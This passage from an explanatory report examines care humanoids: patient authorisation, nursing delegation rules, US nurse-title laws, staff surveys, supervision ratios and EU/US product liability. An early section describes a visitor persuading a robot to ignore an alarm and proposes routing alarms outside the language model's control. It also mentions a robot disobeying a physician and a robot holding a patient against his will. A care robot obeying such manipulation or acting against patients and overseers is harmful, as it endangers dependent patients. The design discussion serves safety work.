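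Logging in works less well at a bedside than at a desk. Patients speak to the robot from their beds, a temporary nurse may not have an account on her first night, and a busy nurse may leave a tablet computer unlocked. A single access level is also too crude. A patient should be able to refuse her own medication but not her neighbour's. Her son can ask for a blanket, but not for the neighbour's notes. A nurse may silence the alarm of a patient she has just examined, and a permission system would need to record which patient that was.

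Even a perfect login system can't ensure that an order is right. The chief physician in the Finnish stories had full authority to give orders, and people still approved of the robot that disobeyed him. A tired nurse with a valid account can name the wrong patient. If the robot obeys every authorised order, it will carry out the mistakes and abuses of the people with the most access. To refuse such an order, it has to judge whether the nurse is mistaken or dishonest, or has a good reason it doesn't know about.

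Language models may judge people unfairly. Azeem and colleagues also asked two older models how much a robot should trust various people as task partners. GPT-3.5 gave low trust to people described as blind, mute or paralysed. Newer models may do better, but a care robot with this bias would be especially likely to distrust the patients who most depend on it.

A robot can leave some of these judgements to people. If an order is unusual but not urgent, it can pause and ask a second member of staff, as nurses do with high-risk drugs. Its designers can also lock dangerous skills, so that no spoken order can make it switch off a life-support machine. Neither measure stops the robot from obeying an order to ignore an alarm, because the harm comes from doing nothing and there is no skill to lock. It is safer to send the alarm straight to the nurses by a route that the language model doesn't control,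 so that they can still respond if a visitor persuades the robot to stay where it is.

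## Whether a nurse can delegate to a robot

When a nurse logs in and tells a humanoid to get Mr Lewis out of bed, she has given it a valid order, but it is less clear whether she has delegated the task. In nursing, delegation means giving a task to another person while remaining accountable for the patient's care. If a robot can take that person's place, existing rules set out what the nurse must check and who is accountable for what. If it can't, the robot is equipment and the nurse has different duties.

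### How delegation works between people

The main American rules are in the *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), published by the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), whose members are the boards that license nurses. The guidelines apply to questions that a state's nursing law does not address.

The guidelines distinguish delegation from assignment. An assignment is routine work that an assistant learned in basic training. Delegation covers a task beyond the assistant's usual role, for which the assistant needs extra training and must show competence. In both cases, the nurse must make sure the assistant does the work properly.

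The nurse who delegates keeps overall accountability for the patient, while the assistant is fully responsible for the task. The employer must appoint a nurse leader to oversee delegation and determine which tasks staff may delegate and to whom, and it should keep the results of competence tests on file. Nobody may delegate nursing judgement, clinical reasoning or critical decisions. A nurse who thinks a task is unsuitable for the assistant should do it herself.

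### One lift and one medicine round

Before delegating a task, a nurse considers five conditions, which American nurses call the five rights of delegation. Suppose a care home has a humanoid strong enough to lift an adult, which AIREC is not. At half past seven, a nurse there wants it to move Mr Lewis from his bed to a wheelchair. At eight, she wants it to take tablets to 12 residents, including Mrs Hall.

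| Condition | Moving Mr Lewis | The eight o'clock round |
|---|---|---|
| **Right task:** the job description or written policy covers it | The home allows robot transfers from bed to chair up to a set weight | The home lets the robot hand over tablets that a pharmacist has packed |
| **Right circumstance:** the patient is stable, and the assistant reports any change | The robot must notice if he winces or turns pale | The robot must notice that Mrs Hall is dizzy today |
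| **Right person:** the assistant has the skills | It has passed tests with people of his size and stiffness | It has passed tests on labels, faces and refusals |
| **Right directions and communication:** the nurse gives specific instructions, and the assistant asks questions and agrees | "Keep his weight off the left leg" | "Call me before giving Mrs Hall her tablet if she feels faint" |
| **Right supervision and evaluation:** the nurse monitors the task, can step in and checks the result | The nurse is close enough to support him | The nurse can come when called, and reads the record afterwards |

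A home could easily write the policies in the first row. The ban on delegating judgement is harder to satisfy, because lifting patients and giving medication both require it. A nurse has to judge whether Mr Lewis is fit to be moved after a bad night, or whether a dizzy woman's tablet should wait. The nurse would have to decide whether to start and leave the robot to carry out the movement.

The decision to stop is harder to assign. The guidelines require an assistant to consult the nurse before making decisions or changing how the task is done. Human assistants understand that they can shift their grip without asking but must ask before putting Mr Lewis in a different chair. For a robot, somebody would have to define that boundary in advance, including what the robot should do if he cries out while the nurse is in another room.

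An assistant must also hand the task back whenever the nurse asks. On a medicine round, the robot can do this by putting down the tray. Halfway through a lift, the nurse can't take a patient out of the robot's arms, so she can regain control only if the robot can first set the patient down.

An assistant also may not pass the task to someone else. A humanoid would be doing that if it called a remote operator for the difficult part of a job, as 1X plans for its home robot. The nurse might never have met the operator or seen proof of their competence. The care home would need to approve the operators as well as the robot.

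### Training, declining and answering for a mistake

The guidelines are written for an assistant who can learn. A robot can meet much of this requirement because a home can test it, file the results and retest it each year. But a software update can change a robot's abilities overnight, so the home would also need to retest it after each significant update. A faulty update could affect every robot in the building at once, whereas poor training of one assistant affects only that assistant's work.

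The guidelines also define an assistant as someone who verbally accepts the task. Assistants should decline if they lack the skill, don't feel comfortable in the circumstances, or haven't done the procedure often enough to do it safely. Declining gives the nurse information she may not have, for example that the assistant last used a standing hoist a year ago.

A robot's software could usefully refuse some tasks, such as a lift when the battery was low, when Mr Lewis weighed more than anyone in the tests, or when he had a plaster cast and no test had included one. It would catch only problems that somebody had anticipated. A language model could also tell the nurse that it was comfortable with the lift, but this would be poor evidence of what the arms could do. Sun and colleagues found that models' text answers were a bad guide to how they behaved when controlling a robot.

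A robot cannot even partly meet the requirement to answer for the task. An assistant who drops a patient has to explain what happened and may lose a certificate and a job, which gives the assistant a reason to be careful. The home can withdraw a robot or have it repaired, and investigators may learn more about the accident from its logs than from a frightened person's account, but the robot has nothing to lose and no duty to explain what happened.

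*Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice* (Tietze and McBride, 2020), a white paper that the American Nurses Association produced with the robot maker Diligent Robotics, noted that delegation policy covered only humans delegating to other humans. It said that a humanoid would take the assistant's place, and that someone would have to settle who accepted responsibility for the task. It also predicted that machines would sometimes delegate to people, as a robot in effect does when it pages a nurse to deal with a refusal.

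Under the current guidelines, a nurse cannot delegate to a robot. The assistant's share of responsibility would have to return to the nurse or pass to the employer or manufacturer, and it may be unfair to blame any of them for a particular mistake. The five conditions are still a useful checklist. Boise State University's *Determining AI's place in nursing with a delegation framework* (2024) describes how four nursing researchers used them to work out suitable uses of language models in nursing education.

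### Treating the robot as equipment

A nurse who isn't delegating to a robot is using it as equipment. Tietze and McBride point out that nurses have always had to learn new machines, such as ventilators and dialysis machines. A modern ventilator adjusts to the patient with each breath, and nobody thinks the nurse has delegated breathing to it. So a device can make small decisions and still be something a nurse uses.

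This view has the advantage of not assuming that a machine can make promises, and it matches what professional bodies tell nurses about software. The College of Nurses of Ontario's *Artificial intelligence in nursing practice* states that AI does not replace a nurse's judgement and that nurses are ultimately responsible for their decisions. *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the American Nurses Association took the same position after a meeting of experts in April 2026.

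But the equipment view asks a lot of the nurse. To use a hoist properly, she needs to know its weight limit, the right sling and the emergency release. For a humanoid, she would need to know at least:

- which kinds of patients the maker tested it with
- what it cannot perceive, such as pain or a trapped catheter
- what makes it halt, and what happens to the patient when it does
- how to lower the patient by hand after a power cut
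- whether the latest update changed any of this

A nurse couldn't predict a humanoid's movements as she can a hoist's. A learned lifting policy may move the robot differently because the patient has shifted a few centimetres, and its developers may not know how it will respond to a posture they never simulated. A humanoid's work is also more varied than a ventilator's, which is a narrow job with a patient who mostly stays in one place. The humanoid may lift someone at half past seven and carry tablets at eight.

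Because the nurse could not predict every movement the robot might make, she would have to watch it more closely. It seems unfair to hold her responsible for a movement that neither she nor the manufacturer could foresee, unless she was watching and had a real chance to prevent the harm.

In Oregon, for example, a nurse might lose legal protection by using a robot instead of an assistant. Under the state's nursing statute, set out in the Oregon Legislature's *Nurses; Long Term Care Administrators* (2025), patients generally can't sue a nurse over the performance of "another person" to whom she delegated care. The protection doesn't apply if that person was following her specific instructions, or if she gave none when she should have. A robot is presumably not another person, so the nurse would seem to have no such protection. Even if it covered robots, it might not help her much, because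 a robot on a medicine round is nearly always following specific instructions.

### Oregon and Washington restrict the title of nurse

In 2024, Hippocratic AI announced software to talk to patients by phone, and compared its cost of $9 an hour with a nurse's $90. Nurses in Oregon and elsewhere were alarmed. Travis Nelson, a nurse and state representative, responded with House Bill 2748, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *As AI advances, Oregon lawmakers seek to specify only humans can be nurses* (2025). The governor signed the bill on 24 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2748* (2025).

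The law prohibits nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from using eight titles or their abbreviations, among them registered nurse, licensed practical nurse, nurse practitioner, certified nursing assistant and certified medication aide. Of these jobs, nursing assistant and medication aide are the closest to what developers want care humanoids to do.

The list does not include the word "nurse" on its own. As Nelson introduced it, the Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 2748* (2025) listed "nurse", "nursing aide" and "nursing assistant". A Senate committee replaced the list in May, and the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Amendments to House Bill 2748* (2025) contain no explanation. Some accounts do not reflect the change, including Werner's *Oregon Becomes First State to Ban AI from Using “Nurse” Title* (2025), which describes a ban on the word "nurse" itself.

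An older section of the statute reserves "nurse" for an "individual" with a nursing qualification and a licence. In *Nurse Title Protections*, Nelson argued for the bill on the grounds that this section protected the title from people but not from technology. If he was right, a company in Oregon cannot legally call its humanoid "Robbie, RN", but this statute doesn't seem to stop it from selling "Nurse Robbie". Other laws, such as those on misleading advertising, might prevent that.

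The larger gap is that the law restricts only titles, so a humanoid without a forbidden title can lift residents, hand out tablets or advise a patient about a wound without breaching it. The statute separately makes it unlawful for "any person" to practise nursing without a licence. A robot isn't a person in the ordinary sense, but lawyers might argue that the company behind it is a person and is practising nursing through the robot.

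Washington's law, House Bill 2155, is broader. It passed the House by 87 votes to 8 and the Senate by 46 to 2 (Washington State Legislature, *House Bill Report HB 2155*, 2026). The governor signed it on 9 March 2026, and it took effect on 11 June, according to the state nurses' association (WSNA, *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse*, 2026).

| | Oregon, House Bill 2748 | Washington, House Bill 2155 |
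|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 11 June 2026 |
| **"Registered nurse" or "RN"** | Prohibited for nonhumans | Prohibited for nonhumans |
| **"Nurse" alone** | Not on the list | Prohibited for nonhumans |
| **Other hints that a machine is a nurse** | Not covered | Prohibited, including words, letters, signs and figures |
| **Lifting, giving tablets and other tasks** | Not listed or restricted | Not listed or restricted |

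In Washington, even a nurse's cap painted on a humanoid might count as a forbidden sign. The cap could matter more than the name to a resident with dementia, who is more likely to notice a uniform than to read a label.

WSNA goes further and reads the law as allowing only licensed humans to provide nursing services, and it counts hospital robots among the technologies affected. The wording of the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2155* (2026) gives this some support, because it bars a person from practising as a registered nurse unless "that human person" has a licence. But the bill doesn't list the tasks that only a nurse may do, so a hospital could still argue that a robot that lifts patients isn't practising nursing.

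Supporters in Oregon and Washington wanted patients to know who or what was caring for them. *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary* (Nieubuurt, 2025) lists patient confusion among the issues that Oregon's House committee discussed. Washington's supporters added that nobody can hold AI accountable when something goes wrong. Jennifer Mensik Kennedy, president of the American Nurses Association, told The Lund Report (republished by Jefferson Public Radio) that the title "nurse" implies education and licensing. She also recalled a demonstration in which an AI program suggested that a low-income diabetic mother eat at the restaurant chain Chipotle and use expensive home care agencies that did not take insurance.

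The bills met little organised opposition. Nobody testified against the bill at Washington's House hearing, and the report gives no reasons for the eight votes against it. In Oregon, the doubts were mostly about whether the bill did enough. Nelson wanted to let patients opt out of care that uses AI, but didn't expect to pass this before the session ended. Another representative, Cyrus Javadi, asked whether such products should carry labels, meet standards or be left alone for now. Kennedy partly favoured waiting to see how the market developed.

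ANA-New York's *2025 End of Session Report* (2025) describes two state laws that restrict the tasks AI can perform in mental health care. Nevada's keeps AI from performing the roles of licensed mental health professionals in schools, and Illinois's prohibits its use for therapeutic decisions. A similar law for nursing would have to specify which parts of a lift or a medicine round need a nurse. Such a law would be harder to draft than a list of titles, but it would protect Mr Lewis better.

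### What nurses and care workers would hand over

In two studies published in August 2026, healthcare workers gave their views on robots that most of them had never used. Tan, Chan and Taye (2026), in *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, interviewed 16 nurses at a Singapore hospital that had tried robots only in small pilots. The nurses said they would gladly hand over lifting, turning and transporting patients, fetching water and looking up information. One hoped for a robot that could also take patients' requests.

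The nurses wanted to keep counselling, reassurance and touch for themselves, and they expected to remain responsible for safety. One said that people "should know how to override it and take over" if a robot malfunctioned, and another worried that the robot might turn out to be extra work. All 16 were women aged 21 to 32, and most had five years' experience or less. Older nurses with injured backs might be keener on a lifting robot, or more sceptical after seeing other machines go unused.

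In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 people with experience of healthcare work, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each watched videos of four kinds of robot and rated them from 1 to 7.

| Kind of robot | Overall rating, US | Overall rating, Mexico and Chile | Intention to use, US | Intention to use, Mexico and Chile |
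|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delivers supplies** | 5.84 | 6.21 | 4.85 | 3.67 |
| **Helps patients into bed** | 5.46 | 6.10 | 4.35 | 3.74 |
| **Measures vital signs** | 5.73 | 6.09 | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| **Helps patients walk** | 6.07 | 6.59 | 4.34 | 3.55 |

Participants liked all four robots, but they considered the bed-transfer robot slightly less useful for their work, by about 0.3 points, than the robots that deliver supplies or measure vital signs. They had read descriptions saying that the robots improved safety, efficiency or accuracy, which may have raised every score. The lower intention to use the robots, especially in Mexico and Chile, may reflect what hospitals there can afford.

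The written answers are more informative about delegation than the scores. One person said that a robot lifting a patient "still has to be watched", so it would not save much time on a busy ward. Others asked who would take the blame if a robot delivered the wrong drugs or dropped someone, and suggested the nurse, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer. Londoño and colleagues do not count how many favoured each, so it is unclear whom most care workers would hold accountable. Participants stressed that caregivers should keep responsibility for decisions affecting patients' health, which agrees with the guidelines but leaves nurses answerable for machines they may not have chosen.

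### How many robots one nurse can watch

The delegation guidelines set no limit on how many assistants a nurse may supervise. She has to judge this from the patients' condition, the assistants' competence and her own ability to oversee the work. For robots, the answer depends on how quickly harm follows the first sign of trouble. A nurse can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to arrive + time to act < time until harm

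Suppose Mr Lewis begins to slip from the robot lifting him and will fall in eight seconds. A nurse beside him might take one second to notice, one to decide and two to get her arms under him. A nurse watching several robots on a screen down the corridor might need 20 seconds just to reach him. She could press a stop button from her desk, but he might keep slipping after the robot stopped.

The nurse also needs a clear view of Mr Lewis. A camera above the bed might show the robot's back but hide his face and the catheter under his thigh. At the bedside, she can see both and hear if his breathing changes.

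So for now each lift needs someone beside the patient throughout. This doesn't require one nurse for every robot, because robots don't lift all the time. Take six robots that each spend six minutes an hour lifting, at random moments. The chance that two or more are lifting at once is

1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 11%

A single nurse would have two patients in the air at once for nearly seven minutes of every hour. The home could prevent this by making each robot wait until she arrived, but six robots would then occupy her for 36 minutes an hour. The robot would save one carer compared with a mobile hoist that needs two. That saving is worthwhile but much smaller than the phrase "autonomous lifting" suggests.

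On a medicine round, the robot can usually wait. Suppose it spends three minutes with each resident and calls the nurse for one resident in ten, and that each call takes her four minutes. It then works for 30 minutes between calls, so the most robots she could keep going is

(30 + 4) / 4 = 8.5

Eight robots would leave the nurse almost no time for anything else, and calls can overlap. Three or four might be manageable.

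This calculation assumes that the robot recognises every case that needs a nurse. If it didn't notice Mrs Hall gripping the bed rail, it wouldn't call. To catch such cases, the nurse would have to look at each resident before the robot gave the tablet. If that took one of the three minutes the robot spends with each resident, three robots would fill all her time, leaving none for calls. The ratio therefore depends mostly on how well the robot notices what it can't handle, and a home should measure this before reducing its staff.

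Richard Booth, a nursing researcher whom Tietze and McBride interviewed, warned that if robots save time, hospitals might give each nurse more patients. Nurses would then have less time to watch the robots.

### Relying on the robot too much

Even a nurse with enough time may stop checking the robot's work properly. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Research on clinicians who use computers to prescribe drugs or read scans has found both errors. Pennic reports that the American Nurses Association's experts named automation bias and the erosion of professional judgement as primary risks to patient safety.

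Some care workers expect the same problem with robots. One nurse in Singapore rated her confidence "50–50" because she feared relying on the robot too much, and a participant in the survey by Londoño and colleagues thought staff might miss important clinical signs. These are predictions, since neither study observed anyone working with a robot over time. Tan and colleagues recommend that hospitals set clear limits on the robot's tasks, rules for calling a nurse, and procedures for when the robot is out of service, rather than treat trust as a matter of each nurse's attitude.

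Over-reliance develops when a machine is nearly always right, unlike alarm fatigue, which develops when it calls too often. The medicine robot described earlier makes 146 mistakes a year, so a nurse who checked all 400 doses a day would find one every two or three days. After hundreds of correct trays in a row, she would probably look less carefully at the next. If she caught only half the mistakes, 73 wrong doses a year would still reach residents.

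Telling nurses to stay alert is unlikely to be enough. Airports keep baggage screeners attentive by occasionally inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images. A care home could occasionally put a wrong tray on the robot, and stop the robot before it reached a resident if the nurse didn't notice. The home could also use these tests to estimate how many real mistakes its staff catch.

Nurses can also lose skills when robots do the work. A participant in the survey feared that trainees would no longer learn to take vital signs, and the same could happen with lifting. The nurse who has to get Mr Lewis out of a stalled robot's arms may not have used a hoist for two years. The delegation guidelines already warn that assistants lose competence in procedures they seldom perform. The same applies to nurses, so a home that buys lifting robots would need to give them regular practice with the hoist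 and the robot's emergency release.

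## How product law classes a care robot and who pays for harm

A nurse can learn a humanoid's weight limit and how its emergency release works only if the maker has worked these out and written them down. Product law determines what the maker must test and disclose before selling a robot, and who must compensate a patient it injures.

In the European Union and the United States, the rules for a care robot depend heavily on its intended purpose, meaning what the company selling it says it is for. A new function can therefore change the rules even if the hardware stays the same. For example, a company might first sell a wheeled humanoid that delivers linen, then release versions that lift patients, call for help and decide whether to withhold a dose.

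### Delivering linen

In the EU, a linen robot is a machine under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The maker must assess the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as a resident leaning on the robot as if it were a walking frame. If the robot will keep learning after the sale, the assessment must include the hazards the maker can foresee from that learning.

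Several of the requirements suit care robots. A robot with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and must be able to tell its operators what it is going to do and why. The maker must also limit the strain on operators, partly by avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A humanoid that is safe only if a nurse watches it all morning would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

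Most makers can assess their own machines, but an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must examine any machine-learning system that performs a safety function, such as stopping the robot before it hits someone, and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this includes software that learned in the factory and no longer changes. A learned program that only plans the robot's route might not need the examination.

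The Regulation exempts machines built for research and temporary use in laboratories. A European version of AIREC would probably be exempt, but a robot that spent six months in people's homes, as the New Hampshire team's did, probably would not.

The EU's AI Act affects the linen robot only indirectly. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took machinery out of most of the Act to avoid overlapping rules. The European Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In the United States, the FDA has no role yet because carrying sheets is not a medical purpose.

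### Lifting a patient

The humanoid is a medical device if its maker intends the lifting to compensate for an injury or disability. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, sorts devices into four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Powered hoists are normally in class I. Their makers must compile a technical file, evaluate the clinical evidence and report serious incidents, but they don't need a notified body to certify the device. A lifting humanoid could plausibly be in class I too, because the class depends mainly on what a device does to the body, and there is no separate rule for software-controlled lifts.

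Some machinery rules still apply where a medical device poses a hazard that machinery law addresses more specifically than medical device law, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy. The rules on stopping are probably among them. An emergency stop must work "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. A power cut must not make the machine drop what it is holding. A robot that froze with a patient above the seat, as AIREC did with its mannequin, would be unlikely to meet the emergency-stop rule.

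The Medical Device Regulation applies only the safety requirements of machinery law, apparently not its procedure for independent assessment. A learned safety system that a notified body had to examine in the linen robot might therefore not need that examination in a class I lift. If that reading is right, the robot would face less outside scrutiny once it began lifting people.

The AI Act may not fill this gap, because AI in a medical device counts as high-risk only if the device needs a notified body, and a class I lift doesn't. If the robot were in a higher class, its maker would have to meet the Act's rules on risk management, automatic logs and human oversight from 2 August 2028. The Act still applies directly to medical devices, although the Commission proposed in December 2025 to take them out of most of it. Parliament and the Council rejected that proposal in May 2026, as the law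 firm Gleiss Lutz reports. According to *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026), Parliament had argued that such products were already heavily regulated and that another layer would add duplication and cost.

These rules may change again. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate AI requirements for medical devices and allowing some updates without a full reassessment, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

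In the United States, the class of a patient lift depends on its power supply. The FDA's *Product Classification* puts lifts that run on mains electricity in class II, the middle of three. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Non-AC-powered patient lift* (1980) puts battery, hydraulic and mechanical lifts in class I, the lowest. Both kinds are exempt from premarket notification, known as 510(k), in which a maker shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale.

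Battery-powered patient lifts are in the lowest class and need no FDA review, but that exemption probably doesn't cover the humanoid. The regulation describes a lift with straps and a sling, and the FDA (2001) explains that the exemption does not extend to devices with a different use or a "different fundamental scientific technology". Two arms controlled by a learned policy seem to be a different technology from a sling on a bar. If no similar device were on sale, the maker could ask the FDA to create a new class for the humanoid, which would require evidence on strength, software and stopping, and perhaps a trial with patients. Even for stair lifts, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Powered patient transport* makes the exemption conditional on appropriate analysis and testing.

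### Calling for help

A humanoid that phones the night nurse when a resident asks works like a call bell and is probably not a medical device in the EU. If the maker intends it to monitor vital signs, it falls into class IIa, or IIb where a change in those signs could mean immediate danger. Fall detection lies between the two, and the maker's wording can determine how the robot is classed. Intuition Robotics' disclaimer that ElliQ is not an emergency device may also keep the robot out of a stricter category.

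The AI Act has a separate list of high-risk uses that doesn't depend on a notified body, and the rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027. The list includes systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, but the Act's introductory text excludes physical states such as pain. A robot would be high-risk under this heading if it read a grimace as fear, but not if it read it as pain. Hyodol's mood labels would probably fall outside the heading too, because they come from transcripts.

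Nothing on the list covers whether the robot should wake a daughter or page a nurse. That choice could expose a private illness or delay an ambulance, but a maker can largely decide how the robot makes it without showing any regulator how well the robot chooses.

### Withholding a dose

A robot that decides whether Mrs Hall should have her ramipril is doing medical work. Under the EU's medical device rules, software that provides information for treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Withholding ramipril might fall into IIb, and withholding insulin into III. In all three classes, a notified body examines the evidence, so the AI Act's high-risk rules will also apply. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, expects one assessment to cover both laws.

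The evidence would have to include how the robot performs with patients like Mrs Hall. A maker could record several thousand morning doses and have clinicians judge each one without seeing the robot's choice. It could then count the tablets the robot wrongly gave and those it wrongly withheld, and would need a separate limit for each count.

European law puts the software in the same class whether it advises a nurse or keeps a medication drawer locked itself. American law distinguishes between the two. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from the FDA's control, provided that the professionals can independently review the reasons for the recommendations. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals from sensors.

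In the United States, a program that suggested withholding the ramipril based on a nurse's readings, and explained why, might therefore not be a medical device. A humanoid that withheld the tablet by itself would be a medical device, because no professional would review its reasons first.

| Function | EU product law | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delivering linen** | Machinery, with new rules from 20 January 2027 | AI requirements through machinery law by 2 August 2028 | Not a medical device |
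| **Lifting a patient** | Medical device, plausibly class I | High-risk from 2 August 2028, but only above class I | A patient lift, but probably too different for the exemption |
| **Calling for help** | Depends on the stated purpose; class IIa or IIb if it monitors vital signs | High-risk from 2 December 2027 if it infers emotions from a face or voice | Depends on the stated purpose |
| **Withholding a dose** | Medical device, class IIa to III | High-risk from 2 August 2028 | Medical device if no professional reviews its reasons |

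### Whether more decisions bring stricter rules

The humanoid is a product at every step, and its maker is responsible for it. The rules tighten most when the robot's purpose changes or when the possible injury is more severe. Making more decisions can also bring stricter rules, and the American exclusion for advisory software and the European rule on self-evolving safety systems both support this, but the effect is smaller.

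This makes some sense, because a patient who falls two feet is hurt just as badly whether a carer or a program caused it. But it works less well for lifting. A hoist can safely be in a low class partly because two carers are watching the patient's face, the straps and the catheter. If a humanoid took over some of that watching and stayed in class I, its classification would still be based on carers doing all of it.

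The high-risk rules for products do not apply to AI systems on the market before 2 August 2028 unless their design changes significantly. Under the July 2026 amendment, a model qualifies for this exemption if its maker lawfully sold one unit of the same type and model before that date. A company that sold a single dose-withholding humanoid in July 2028 could keep selling that model for years, although models intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

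The German politician Sergey Lagodinsky called an earlier version of this provision "a loophole" (Joana Soares, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, 2026). The provision gives makers a reason to sell early and then avoid major improvements that would make the newer rules apply. The medical device rules would still apply to a robot sold early.

### What the safety standards ask

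Legislation sets goals, for example that a machine must be stable enough not to fall over, and technical standards fill in the details. The standards are usually voluntary, but if a maker follows one that the EU has formally recognised, the authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The main standard for robots that help people in daily life is ISO 13482, from 2014. It requires makers to analyse hazards such as collisions, battery faults and instability, and includes a section on incorrect autonomous decisions. A second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final-draft stage by mid-2026. It covers physical contact between people and robots, but excludes medical applications. The earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), also sets no requirements for transporting people. The new edition should therefore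 help the maker of the linen robot much more than the maker of the robot that carries Mr Lewis to his wheelchair.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a normal stop ends with the power to the motors switched off, which would make a two-legged humanoid collapse because it has to balance actively. The Regulation does allow a stop that keeps the power on, if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. In 2025, ISO began work on a standard for actively balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, but it covers industrial robots, which don't normally carry patients. A heavy wheeled base avoids much of the problem, though AIREC's narrow balance limits show that a robot on wheels can still tip over.

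IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report, gives non-binding guidance on autonomy in medical equipment. It separates four functions that a person or a machine might perform: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. For Mrs Hall's tablet, a robot might measure her blood pressure and list three options (give the tablet, wait or call the nurse), then let the nurse choose. A maker can use this breakdown to find where staff might lose track of what the machine is doing. The four functions overlap with the four decisions used here, but deciding whom to tell is not a separate function.

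### A fall after a software update

Suppose a hospital in an EU country buys the lifting version in March 2027. One night in October, the maker installs an update that changes how the two arms share a patient's weight. The next morning the robot drops a patient, Mr Lewis, and he breaks his hip. A nurse is standing beside him but cannot catch him.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), governs his claim against the manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still cover earlier ones. His claims against the hospital and the nurse depend on national law.

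| Against | What Mr Lewis must prove | What would help him | The likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer** | The robot was defective, he was injured, and the defect caused the injury | It dropped him in an ordinary lift, hours after an update | He lunged, or nobody could have discovered the fault |
| **Hospital** | It failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the fall | It let updates install without retesting the robot | A reasonable test would not have revealed the fault |
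| **Nurse** | She fell short of what a careful nurse would do, and this caused the fall | She ignored a warning or the weight limit | She followed her training and had no time to catch him |

Mr Lewis's strongest claim is against the manufacturer, because he doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the needs of the intended users, so the maker of a patient lift can't excuse a fall by arguing that the patient was frail.

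The law also makes his case easier to prove. A court presumes that the robot was defective if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, and dropping a patient during a routine lift looks like such a malfunction. It presumes that a defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

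Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. The Directive removes this defence if the defect results from software under the manufacturer's control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that froze its design to stay outside the AI Act could still be liable for leaving out a safety fix.

The manufacturer might argue instead that no one could have discovered the fault given the state of scientific knowledge. This defence could matter for a learned policy, whose mistakes are hard to predict. But it depends on what could have been discovered, not on what the maker knew. If a simulated patient as stiff as Mr Lewis would have exposed the fault, the defence should fail even if the maker never ran that simulation. Member states may also abolish the defence.

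Mr Lewis should ask for the robot's records quickly. The Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to keep data on safety-related decisions for one year, and only for the authorities. He has three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and who was liable, but if he waited 14 months, the record of what the robot sensed in October might be gone. Once his claim is plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it has, and a refusal creates a presumption of defect. However, the manufacturer might not be at fault for deleting data it no longer had to keep.

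The fault may lie with a supplier, such as the company that wrote the policy for the arms. Mr Lewis can claim the full amount from either the supplier or the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can also claim it from the importer. The manufacturer cannot reduce his compensation on the ground that the nurse also made a mistake. A court may reduce it if he was at fault himself, but a muscle spasm seems very unlikely to count as fault.

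The hospital's position depends more on the country. In Germany, the law presumes that a provider made an error if a risk it could fully control harms a patient, and courts have applied this to falls that happened while staff were moving a patient. It is unclear whether a hospital fully controls a robot whose software changes overnight, though it would be odd if the hospital could escape the presumption by choosing a less predictable machine.

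If the hospital's own engineers had rewritten the arm software without the maker's consent, the hospital might count as a manufacturer. It would do so only if the change was a substantial modification, which broadly means a change that the maker did not plan, that adds or increases a risk, and that meets the technical conditions in the relevant safety law.

The claim against the nurse looks weakest. If nobody told her about the update and she was standing where the instructions required, Mr Lewis would probably lose. Even if she was careless, her employer would usually pay. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

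A claim over a wrongly withheld tablet would be much harder to prove than one over a fall. If Mrs Hall, who is 84, had a stroke three weeks after the robot began skipping her ramipril, the manufacturer would argue that she might have had one anyway. Other wrongs may fall outside the Directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. If a robot held Mr Lewis against his will for ten minutes without injuring him, he would have to rely on national law, probably in a claim against the hospital.

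### Making the robot itself liable

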